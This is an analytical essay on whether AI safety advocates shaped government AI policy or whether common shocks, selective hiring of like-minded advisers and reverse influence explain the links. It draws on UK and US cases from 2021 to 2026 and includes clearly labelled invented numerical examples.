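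Public concern then held steady. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts it at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. A single shock would produce this pattern of one jump followed by a plateau. Coefficient Giving doubled its annual spending between 2024 and 2025 without a matching rise in concern, which casts some doubt on David Sacks's claim that its money made Americans pessimistic. However, the money might have kept concern from falling, and most of it was spent on other things. Among adults under 30, concern did rise, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Legislators' attention also kept growing. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 21% more mentions in 2024 than in 2023, in a smaller set of 75 countries.

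### Did the shock move the advocates?

Safety groups changed less abruptly than officials because many of them, including CSET and Horizon, already had money and staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, and estimates that all the field's main funders together gave about a sixth of that amount in 2024.

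The field also had a financial shock in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the Future Fund, a large new source of grants, and advocates lost money they were counting on. Any comparison of their activity before and after that month therefore mixes the effects of the two events. New groups appeared in Washington over the following year, as the common shock explanation predicts, but there is no good monthly data on advocacy spending to date the change precisely.

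ChatGPT's release may also have affected advocates indirectly. Some critics say that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT brought interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. The paper gives no data for this explanation, but it would account for why advocates and officials might respond to the same event several months apart.

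ChatGPT's release was only partly an outside event for the safety groups, though the argument so far treats it as one. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) lists OpenAI among the organisations that AI researchers founded to understand and shape the technology's effects on society. Open Philanthropy helped to fund OpenAI, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, a method the company later used to make ChatGPT. The release on 30 November 2022 did not depend on any particular briefing in 2023, but without the whole AI safety movement, ChatGPT might have come out later or from a different company.

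### What governments did before ChatGPT

Governments had taken up some of the safety groups' concerns before ChatGPT's release. Few governments wrote about such risks at the time, but the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks and pursues aims its makers did not intend.

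Many existing ties between British officials and safety groups might explain it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had been in contact with officials for years, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had published recommendations on extreme risks three months earlier. Belfield, of the Cambridge centre, wrote in 2020 that AI researchers and campaigners had proposed the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. However, he was describing the successes of his own community, and those contributions may not have changed the strategies.

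Other causes are also credible. DeepMind had been working in London since 2010 with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence, so officials could have heard of the idea from a prominent British company. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser until November 2020, had written about the dangers of advanced AI before he entered government. The pandemic had made rare catastrophes a more respectable subject. The sentence was also easy to include in a strategy mostly about investment, skills and business use of AI.

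The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 set rules according to a system's intended use, which left a gap for models with many uses. The Future of Life Institute argued that year that the Act should cover them. Slovenia was then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council, and on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, it circulated a draft with a new article on general-purpose AI. The article mostly exempted the makers of such systems and left the duties with whoever put them to a risky use, which was closer to what large technology companies wanted. France took over the chair and in 2022 proposed duties for the makers. The member states' ambassadors approved a version of these duties on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release.

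Advocates had ties to the process, but so did many others. Belfield reports that 52 experts from academia, civil society and industry had advised the Commission, and that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that regulation would build on their work. European firms that used other companies' models had their own reason to want those models' makers to carry some of the legal burden. A careful lawyer could also have found the gap in the draft unaided. ChatGPT cannot have caused these clauses, but an earlier common shock might have. Specialists had seen from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 that one model could do many different jobs.

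Influence is more plausible for the export controls of 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET, whose main donor was Open Philanthropy, had published detailed studies recommending controls on chipmaking equipment. Several CSET staff then joined the National Security Council, including CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, though he had left for RAND by the time the rule appeared. Influence is plausible here because the proposals were specific and people who had worked on them held posts close to the decision.

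Yet the policy also had a history that owed little to AI safety. The Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines from China. The Commerce Department cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses to justify the 2022 rule, and did not mention the risk that people might lose control of AI. Even if rivalry with China made some rule likely, CSET's work may have affected which machines and chips it covered.

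### Does the public lead Congress?

ChatGPT came too late to explain those decisions, but speaking first does not by itself show that someone caused them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether public attention to AI leads attention in Congress. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He counted them by week and recorded whether they framed AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition.

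Schiff first compared the series in pairs, using a model (ARIMA) that accounts for each week's similarity to earlier weeks. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets that week, 22.4% above their average of 6.7. When congressional tweets rose by one standard deviation, public tweets rose only 2.4% above their average. The link between public and congressional tweets was about as strong for tweets on innovation, at 20.2%, but the links for ethics and competition could have been due to chance.

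He then fitted a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of the three series one week ahead from the previous two weeks of all three. Public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress's attention had no detectable effect on the public's.

Schiff warns that the paired results "cannot safely be interpreted causally", because an outside event could drive both series. He thinks this less likely where the relationship runs mostly one way. But a common shock can produce a one-way relationship if it reaches one group sooner. Suppose unpredictable news breaks each week, the public tweets about it at once, and members of Congress, whose staff must approve their posts, follow a week later:

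public tweets this week = this week's news

congressional tweets this week = 0.1 × last week's news

Public tweets now perfectly predict the next week's congressional tweets, and congressional tweets do not predict public tweets, although neither group reads the other. Similarly, a think tank that responds to a new model within days would seem to lead a senator who responds a month later. The 22.4% figure compares tweets from the same week, so it does not show which group tweeted first.

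Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release and don't track advocacy groups separately, so they cannot show whether those groups led Congress. They do show that the public on Twitter did not drive every shift in what Congress tweeted about AI. The share of Congress's AI tweets that raised ethics rose from almost zero to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. The share of Congress's AI tweets about international competition rose from near zero to about a quarter, which fits the view that the chip controls grew out of concerns already present in Washington.

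### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of how policies reach the agenda allows for both a shock and a campaign. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) used it to study American AI policy. In Kingdon's account, people come to see a condition as a problem because of events and statistics. Meanwhile, specialists work on proposals, dropping those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable, and elections and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. These processes run largely separately. When they coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and people with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem that has suddenly drawn attention.

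This gives people who believe safety groups influenced policy a good reply to the common shock explanation. They can accept that ChatGPT's release determined when governments acted and still argue that prepared proposals determined what governments did. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, only 30% of local officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Officials who want regulation but don't know what it should contain are likely to welcome a draft. Schiff had reached a similar view in a paper he last revised a month before ChatGPT's release. He found many general statements about ethics but few concrete measures in 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, and thought officials might be receptive to people who could supply such measures. Britain's 2023 AI taskforce and summit fit this account, since they came months after ChatGPT and drew on people who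 had studied these risks for years.

ChatGPT's release gave other groups a chance to influence policy too, though. Congress heard seven times as many witnesses on AI in 2023 as in 2022, but the share from Stanford HAI's category that includes non-profits and civil society rose only from 28% in the 2021–22 Congress to 33% in the next. The local officials most favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers (76%), neither of them a main demand of the safety groups. The attention also led to fewer new laws than one might expect. Congress passed one of the 181 AI bills proposed in 2023, and the number of AI laws passed across 128 countries and territories fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023.

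Kingdon's account can also fit almost any outcome, because some group will usually have asked for something like the policy that passed. A stricter test is whether the final text contains details that only one group had proposed before the shock. The EU's clauses on general-purpose AI pass only the timing part of this test. They were in the draft before ChatGPT's release, and negotiators made them tougher in 2023, but too many people had wanted such clauses to credit them to a single group.

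### Dividing the credit

If a policy needs both a shock and a campaign to pass, it is not obvious how much credit each deserves. The following probabilities of a policy passing are invented.

| | No campaign | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **No shock** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Shock** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose the shock and the campaign both happen, giving a 0.8 chance of the policy change. Without the campaign the chance would have been 0.3, so the campaign's counterfactual effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Without the shock it would have been 0.1, so the shock's effect is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. These effects add up to 1.2, more than the total of 0.8, because both include the extra 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4 that the shock and the campaign produce only in combination. An advocate who credits the campaign with 0.5 and a sceptic who credits ChatGPT with 0.7 can therefore both be right.

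The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result among its causes so that the shares add up to the total. The method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one contributes, and averages those contributions. The shock adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is 0.5. The campaign adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. Each share equals the cause's effect alone plus half of the extra 0.4 that the two produce together.

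Splitting the 0.4 equally is an assumption, since the table doesn't determine how to divide it. Shapley shares are the only ones that meet four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, a cause that never changes anything gets nothing, causes that always add the same amount get the same share, and shares from separate results can be added together. Calculating them requires all four chances in the table, but we can observe at most one outcome from one cell.

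The shares also depend on how the causes are listed. Suppose the campaign consisted of two organisations, and neither would have achieved anything without the other. The chances in the table stay the same, but with three causes instead of two, the shock's share falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. The two organisations get about 0.18 each, or 0.37 together, compared with 0.3 when the campaign counts as one cause. An analyst could therefore give advocates more credit by counting them separately.

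A funder deciding on a grant has to estimate its counterfactual effect before knowing whether a shock will come. If a shock had seemed 20% likely in 2021, the campaign's expected effect would have been 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Once the shock had arrived, the same campaign's effect was 0.5. A funder who judges the grant by the later figure will expect too much from the next one, unless another shock is coming.

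## Do officials choose advisers who already agree with them?

ChatGPT's release could have made officials worry about AI in 2023 without a safety group persuading them. Selective recruitment, which brings together people who already agree, can explain why some of those officials soon had advisers from the safety groups. A worried official has good reason to hire someone who shares the worry and knows more about it. Advocates offer briefings and staff to sympathetic officials because they get further with them than with hostile ones. And people who care about AI risk apply for jobs where they can work on it.

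### Lobbying as help for allies

In a 1963 study of American trade policy, Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found a similar pattern among lobbyists, who concentrated on legislators who already strongly supported them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argued that the point of lobbying is usually to help allies rather than to change minds. Legislators care about many issues but lack the staff time to work on them all, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist gives an ally research, draft text and news of what other legislators are planning, which helps the ally get more done towards a goal they already shared.

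Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 30 of them on AI. If a lobbyist does ten hours of the office's work and the office still divides its time in the same proportions, it will put three of the hours it saves into AI. An office that spends 2% of its time on AI would add only 12 minutes of AI work. A lobbyist who cares only about AI should therefore help the first office.

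Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the office has to put in its own time to use the help. If the lobbyist adds half an hour for each hour the office spends on AI, 30 hours of office time produce 45 hours of work. Because each hour spent on AI now achieves more, the office may also move staff to AI from other issues, which then get less staff time.

The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided. Among equally committed allies, they should prefer those who can get the most done, such as party leaders and committee chairs. Legislators should also seek out lobbyists who agree with them, and Hall and Deardorff cite research finding that congressional offices often do. Groups that can't offer votes or campaign money should also get access, because their research is useful.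 Politico found fellows in the offices of the senators running the Senate's AI inquiry, which fits these predictions well. But a plan to persuade the most powerful senators could have led to the same placements, so we can't tell from them which happened.

But the theory does change where to look for influence. In the invented example of 200 offices, ties had no effect on whether an office backed the bill. Hall and Deardorff would expect that, since allies were going to back it anyway. They would still expect the ties to lead offices to write more amendments and win over more colleagues, but counting supporters would not show that the ties had either effect. The theory also makes sense of the denials that followed Politico's reporting. A senator whose adviser helped with something the senator already wanted can honestly say that nobody influenced the decision, even if little would have happened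 without the help.

Other researchers have applied the idea beyond ordinary lawmaking. Hall and Miler used it to explain why legislators challenge the decisions of government agencies, even though doing so takes a lot of work for little reward. Serlin and You (2026) take it up as an alternative to the view that lobbyists exchange favours for trade policy. They say that view fits poorly with much of the evidence on how lobbying works.

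Hall and Deardorff's account may fit AI policy in 2023 less well. They expect direct lobbying to aim at changing a legislator's mind only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon, partly because most legislators' positions on most issues are hard to shift. AI was a new subject and many officials had no settled position on it, so they may have been easier to persuade than officials in a long-running fight over tariffs or farm subsidies. But few AI bills came to a vote that year.

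### Britain in 2023

In 2023 the British government set up an AI taskforce, appointed a critic of the AI race to lead it and held the first global summit on AI safety. The dates of these decisions help show which advisers could have influenced them.

The UK government announced the taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy that cited ChatGPT and its Google rival, Bard. The taskforce's stated aim was to build "sovereign capability" in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such chatbots. On 13 April, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later became its chair, published an essay in the Financial Times. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) warned that such a system could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to a summary by Longreads, Hogarth wanted companies to cooperate more, spend more on safety research and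 accept some government oversight.

Eleven days after Hogarth's essay, the UK government committed £100 million to the taskforce. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop", but most of it concerned economic growth and better public services. The money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services. Ministers had announced the taskforce a month before the essay, so the essay cannot have inspired it, and eleven days would have been very little time for an essay to lead to funding. Ministers clearly wanted advisers who understood AI at this point, but there is much less sign that they wanted one who feared extinction.

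The taskforce's emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the UK government appointed Hogarth. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, mentioned "vital AI safety research" near the top. Hogarth then appealed for recruits, saying "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Ministers had described the same money differently in April.

Much of this change happened in public before Hogarth had the job. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. On 7 June the government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which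 mentioned the experts' warning of the week before. The government appointed Hogarth eleven days later.

A worried government therefore seems to have chosen Hogarth because he was worried too, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The announcement praised his business experience and his annual reports on AI without mentioning the essay. Governments also talk to candidates before they appoint them, so Hogarth could have influenced ministers in May. But a national newspaper had published his views two months before the announcement, and it's hard to believe that nobody in Downing Street had noticed.

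Matt Clifford's case is different, because his link to Sunak came before Sunak's concern. Clifford was a venture capitalist who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025) describes how an OpenAI board member showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2022, and how Clifford then arranged for Sunak, who was not yet prime minister, to meet Sam Altman. According to Clarke's sources, the demonstration impressed Sunak, but he didn't immediately grasp its implications, and the public reaction to ChatGPT's release surprised him. This suggests that early access alone was not enough to persuade him.

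After the release, the government turned to Clifford. He helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to a September 2024 TIME profile. The April announcement named him as its interim adviser, and he later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The shock seems to have made an existing tie valuable. Clifford could have affected both the taskforce and the summit before Hogarth arrived, so he is more likely than Hogarth to have influenced policy, although the record doesn't show what he advised.

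Neither man came from an AI safety organisation, however. If safety groups influenced Sunak, they probably did so less directly, by changing what investors, company heads and newspapers were saying. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action, and pointed to the Center for AI Safety's statement. The statement may have encouraged him to announce the summit, but it can't have introduced him to the subject, because he had discussed it with the three company heads six days before. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), mainly credits ChatGPT with "galvanising concerns". They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank close to the safety movement, so one might have expected them to give the movement more credit.

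A House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London as early as 2018, as Ritchie and colleagues note. The committee had ethics in mind and thought AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. A British government that wanted to lead on AI might therefore have held some kind of summit without any of these advisers, but its choice of safety as the subject still needs explaining.

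Clifford gave his own explanation to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He said Sunak had seen that existing models surprised their own makers and that companies would release much more powerful ones in 2024. Clifford was crediting the prime minister's judgement and the technology, but advisers usually credit the person they work for, and he may have supplied some of the reasoning himself.

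Hogarth's appointment then led to more selection, because his public views helped to attract applicants who shared them. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied his appeal for staff to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, pointed readers to his essay and added that he seemed to take existential risk seriously. Eleven weeks after he started, the taskforce had researchers from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft, according to its progress report, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

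By that autumn, safety groups had several links to the British government. Most of these links followed from the choice of Hogarth as chair, so they are not independent evidence of influence. If Sunak chose him because the two men already shared a concern, that choice could explain all the links.

Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, and Sunak became an adviser to the company in 2025. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* treats Clifford's move as an embarrassment for Britain's hopes of technological independence. But his job does not show that Anthropic influenced him in 2023. Companies also choose like-minded people, and Anthropic might have hired him because of what he already believed.

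### The Horizon fellowship

People apply to the Horizon fellowship because they want to work on technology policy. Horizon picks the fellows, trains them and introduces them to possible hosts. The hosts then interview fellows and decide whether to take them, and fellows decide where they want to go. Open Philanthropy could therefore pay for a placement without choosing either the person or the office.

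Some of the host senators had been interested in AI for years. Todd Young co-sponsored a bill in 2017 to create a federal advisory committee on AI, and Martin Heinrich helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Horizon did not exist until 2022, so its fellows could not have prompted either senator's interest in the subject.

But an office can be interested in AI without fearing it. The 2017 bill was mostly about jobs, competitiveness and bias. Suppose an office in 2023 has no view on catastrophic risk and wants a fellow who understands AI. If eight of the ten available fellows are worried about catastrophe, the office will probably get a worried one without looking for one. Its earlier views would explain why it has a fellow, but not why the fellow holds those opinions. A later change in the office's view of catastrophe would then be much better evidence of influence than if the office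 had read the candidates' writing and picked the most worried.

A host can choose freely from a pool that a funder helped to create, so the makeup of the pool matters as much as the host's freedom to choose. Horizon says it has no policy goals, and its fellows work on several technologies, but even a politically neutral selection process could produce a lopsided pool if people worried about AI are more likely to apply. To measure this, a researcher would need to know what applicants and fellows believed before the fellowship began, and which of them each office turned down.

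A fellow on an outside salary is also a literal example of Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, because the office gets a full-time worker for free. Their theory predicts that the office will use some of that time for its own priorities. This seems to have happened with the fellows in Young's office and at the Senate Commerce Committee, who by their hosts' accounts spent most of their time on subjects other than AI. A funder can count both as placements in important offices, but neither would have produced much AI policy.

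### President Trump's advisers

Supporters of AI safety can make the same mistake about their opponents. In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, to lead the White House's work on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior AI adviser. Both sided with the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly and with few rules. Sacks had argued against early regulation on his podcast, and Krishnan's firm had campaigned against it. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

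Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's order, a year before he named either man. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, and new presidents routinely undo their predecessors' orders. The appointments and the revocation therefore don't by themselves show that Silicon Valley investors had captured the president's AI policy. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, so he had some access before the platform came out but, as far as the record shows, not before the rally.

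The evidence for selection is stronger here than in Britain. Trump's position was public a year before the appointments, whereas Sunak's meeting about existential threats came less than four weeks before Hogarth's appointment. But Trump's earlier position covered only some of the policies an adviser might affect. In December 2025 he signed an order, which Sacks had pushed for, directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 platform hadn't mentioned state laws. Trump dislikes AI rules and might have signed the order without Sacks, and large technology companies wanted the same thing. Still, Sacks's influence is more plausible for this order than for the revocation.

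Dean Ball is a similar case. He had written against California's proposed AI safety law before he joined the White House science office in April 2025, where he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. His earlier writing helps explain why the White House wanted him, but we can't tell from it which parts of the plan another critic of regulation would have left out.

### ControlAI's briefings

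When advocates ask for meetings, lawmakers decide whether to accept, and those who do may already agree with them. ControlAI, a London non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, invites lawmakers to briefings and asks them to support a public statement. One of its staff, Leticia García Martínez, reported having briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and by December that year over 100 parliamentarians had backed its campaign. The ratio of signers to people briefed could be high even if the briefings changed nobody's mind, so it doesn't measure how persuasive they were.

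Suppose a parliament has 1,000 members, 200 of whom already sympathise with the campaign. Half of the sympathisers and 5% of the others accept a meeting. If asked, 60% of the sympathisers and 5% of the others would sign, and a briefing does not change either rate.

| Members | Number | Briefed | Briefed members who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Others | 800 | 40 | 2 |
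| All | 1,000 | 140 | 62 |

The campaign can truthfully report that 44% of the lawmakers it briefed signed. If it had briefed all 1,000, the figure would have been 16%. The difference comes entirely from who took the meeting. Neither figure measures persuasion, because everyone who signed would have done so without a briefing.

The success rate also barely changes when briefings do persuade members. If briefings doubled the chance that an unsympathetic member signs, from 5% to 10%, the campaign would gain two signatures and its success rate would rise from 44% to 46%. A better test of the briefings would be to ask similar lawmakers to sign without briefing them, and compare the two groups' signing rates.

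The campaign still had an effect, because it produced the list of signatures even if it changed no opinions. Seeing a hundred colleagues on the list may also make a sympathetic lawmaker more willing to speak up. That would be influence through organising allies, which Hall and Deardorff consider the usual kind.

### What a like-minded adviser can add

Selective recruitment explains why an official and an adviser agree, but the official might still have acted differently without the adviser. A prime minister who is worried about AI may have no idea what to do about it. An adviser who shares the worry can supply a plan, hire people who know how to test a model, and keep working on it when the prime minister turns to other issues. An official and an adviser who share a goal may also disagree about how to reach it, as Hall and Deardorff acknowledge. A mildly concerned official may hire a very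 concerned adviser and end up somewhere in between.

One way to look for such effects is to compare what an official wanted when the adviser arrived with what happened afterwards. Clifford gave the parliamentary committee a rough version of this comparison. In the summer of 2023, he said, the organisers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. By November they also had a declaration signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, plans for a joint scientific report and two further summits, and an agreement by leading AI companies to let governments test new models before release. Clifford was describing his own team's success, and other governments and the companies had to consent to all of it. Still, he put these results at about the upper end of what the organisers had hoped for, and a prime minister's prior concern does not by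 itself explain why the summit did that well.

An adviser can also easily get too much credit for companies' cooperation. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models before Hogarth took the job, according to the government's announcement of his appointment. His team may have turned that promise into working tests.

The taskforce's hiring is easier to credit to its chair. In its progress report, the taskforce said it had increased the government's expertise in frontier AI tenfold in eleven weeks, measured by its researchers' combined years of experience. A chair from another background might have recruited more slowly, or spent the money on AI for hospitals and schools, as the April announcement had suggested. But ministers who already wanted safety research by June might have told any chair to hire the same kind of people.

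A lasting effect should still be visible after the original official loses interest or leaves. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 kept it, later renaming it. Sunak's personal views cannot explain that decision. Labour may have had its own reasons to want such a body, but closing one that already had staff, equipment and working relations with the companies would also have been harder than not creating one.

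The most useful missing document is the brief that officials gave to candidates for the taskforce's chair in the spring of 2023. If it already described the job as safety research, ministers had made the main choice and recruited someone to carry it out. If it still described an effort to build and buy British AI, and the plan changed only after officials had talked to Hogarth, he would deserve much more of the credit for the £100 million going to safety research.

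## Do governments shape what safety advocates say?

An official who hires a like-minded adviser has their agreement from the start. Agreement can also come later through reverse influence, if advocates adjust what they say to suit officials. If ministers start talking about security and safety groups then do the same, the two sides will seem closer even though the groups have changed nothing in government.

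### How officials change what advocates ask for

Even without pressure, advocates may drop demands they expect officials to refuse. A group that sees no chance of licensing may ask for voluntary testing instead. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, discusses this kind of choice openly in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She wrote it after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety".

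Whittlestone recommends three responses when a government loses interest. Advocates can keep trying to persuade officials and the public that the risks are serious. They can prepare policies for when an AI failure or a startling new capability revives interest. Or they can treat officials' interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal officials already have. Her examples are improving the government's ability to monitor AI, preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure, and using AI to develop vaccines, which may appeal to officials who want growth.

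In that last approach, advocates choose which ideas to publish according to the government's priorities. A group might have twenty proposals that would reduce risk and publish only the four that could also increase growth. Whittlestone warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences, but someone who read only the four published proposals would still underestimate how much the group and the government disagreed. Her article gives advice, so it doesn't show how many groups work this way.

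Advocates can gain access and contracts by using official language. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, in which outside organisations help it develop ways to test AI. The National (2026) reported that NIST wanted the name to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption, and to fit President Trump's AI action plan. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to NIST. A safety group that refused would lose its place. But NIST also restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security, so a safety group that stayed might have done much the same work as before.

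Governments also choose the questions in public consultations. In February 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan, soon after Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Just Security describes the answers, including those from CSET and CNAS, as advice on advancing US technological leadership without stifling innovation. A group that answers such a request will probably write about leadership even if it wouldn't have done so unprompted, so the number of times the word appears in the answers partly reflects the request.

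Creating or renaming an institute has a similar effect, because it changes the purpose of advocates' main partner in government. A biologist who studies how AI might help someone build a pathogen can truthfully call the work safety, security or science, and will probably choose the word in the institute's name.

Officials may ask outside groups to campaign for something they already want, which political scientists call reverse lobbying. President Taft told Congress in December 1911 that the country needed a central organisation for business, and the US Chamber of Commerce formed the following April. A minister who wants more money for an AI institute could likewise encourage a think tank to make the case for it. The extra money would then look like the think tank's achievement. The request might be only a phone call, so public documents would rarely reveal it.

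### New names for two institutes

The British and American governments have both renamed their main AI testing bodies.

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
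| By October 2026 | | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's own vocabulary had changed, however. In June 2023 he had appealed for recruits by saying he had £100 million to spend on "AI safety".

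Earlier documents mostly support the two men's account of the work. The declaration from the 2023 summit singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse as examples of what safety tests covered. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of the newer safety think tanks, and came out four months before Kyle's announcement. So safety advocates were already using "safety" for much of what Kyle would call "security".

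The 2023 declaration also raised the problem of controlling AI that does not do what people intend. Kyle's announcement left this out, but the institute continued to work on it and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The new name may have suited many safety groups, which cared more about biological weapons than about bias. But the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI. So not every outside group adopted the government's framing.

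Kyle may have been responding to another government as well. He made his announcement less than four weeks after Trump took office and three days after Vance's speech in Paris. If British officials and advocates both changed their language to keep Washington interested, the changes would have coincided without either group influencing the other.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department still gave CAISI several national security tasks, such as testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. It also asked CAISI to assess international competition in AI and guard American companies against "burdensome"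 foreign rules. The American shift was therefore towards competition and innovation as much as security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who saw the "core mission" continuing and said that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". Carson spoke after Lutnick, as reverse influence predicts. But ARI's name had included "innovation" since 2023, so he did not learn the word from Lutnick. He may also have been trying to influence the administration, because praising it for continuing the tests could make them harder to abandon.

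Not everyone in government wanted the same frame. In June 2026, a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Advocates dealing with both Congress and the White House could have adapted their framing to either one.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI using the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, which would include a spam filter. Trump called people "the enemy" if they still said "artificial intelligence".

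Safety advocates had used "superintelligence" for much longer, to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, made it the title of a 2014 book about the dangers of such a system. It would be a mistake to call Trump's order a success for advocates, even though a document search would find the word in their writing more than a decade earlier. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, explains the new name as part of an attempt by political and technology leaders to overcome public hostility to AI and data centres. He identifies Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the name's leading promoter in the industry.

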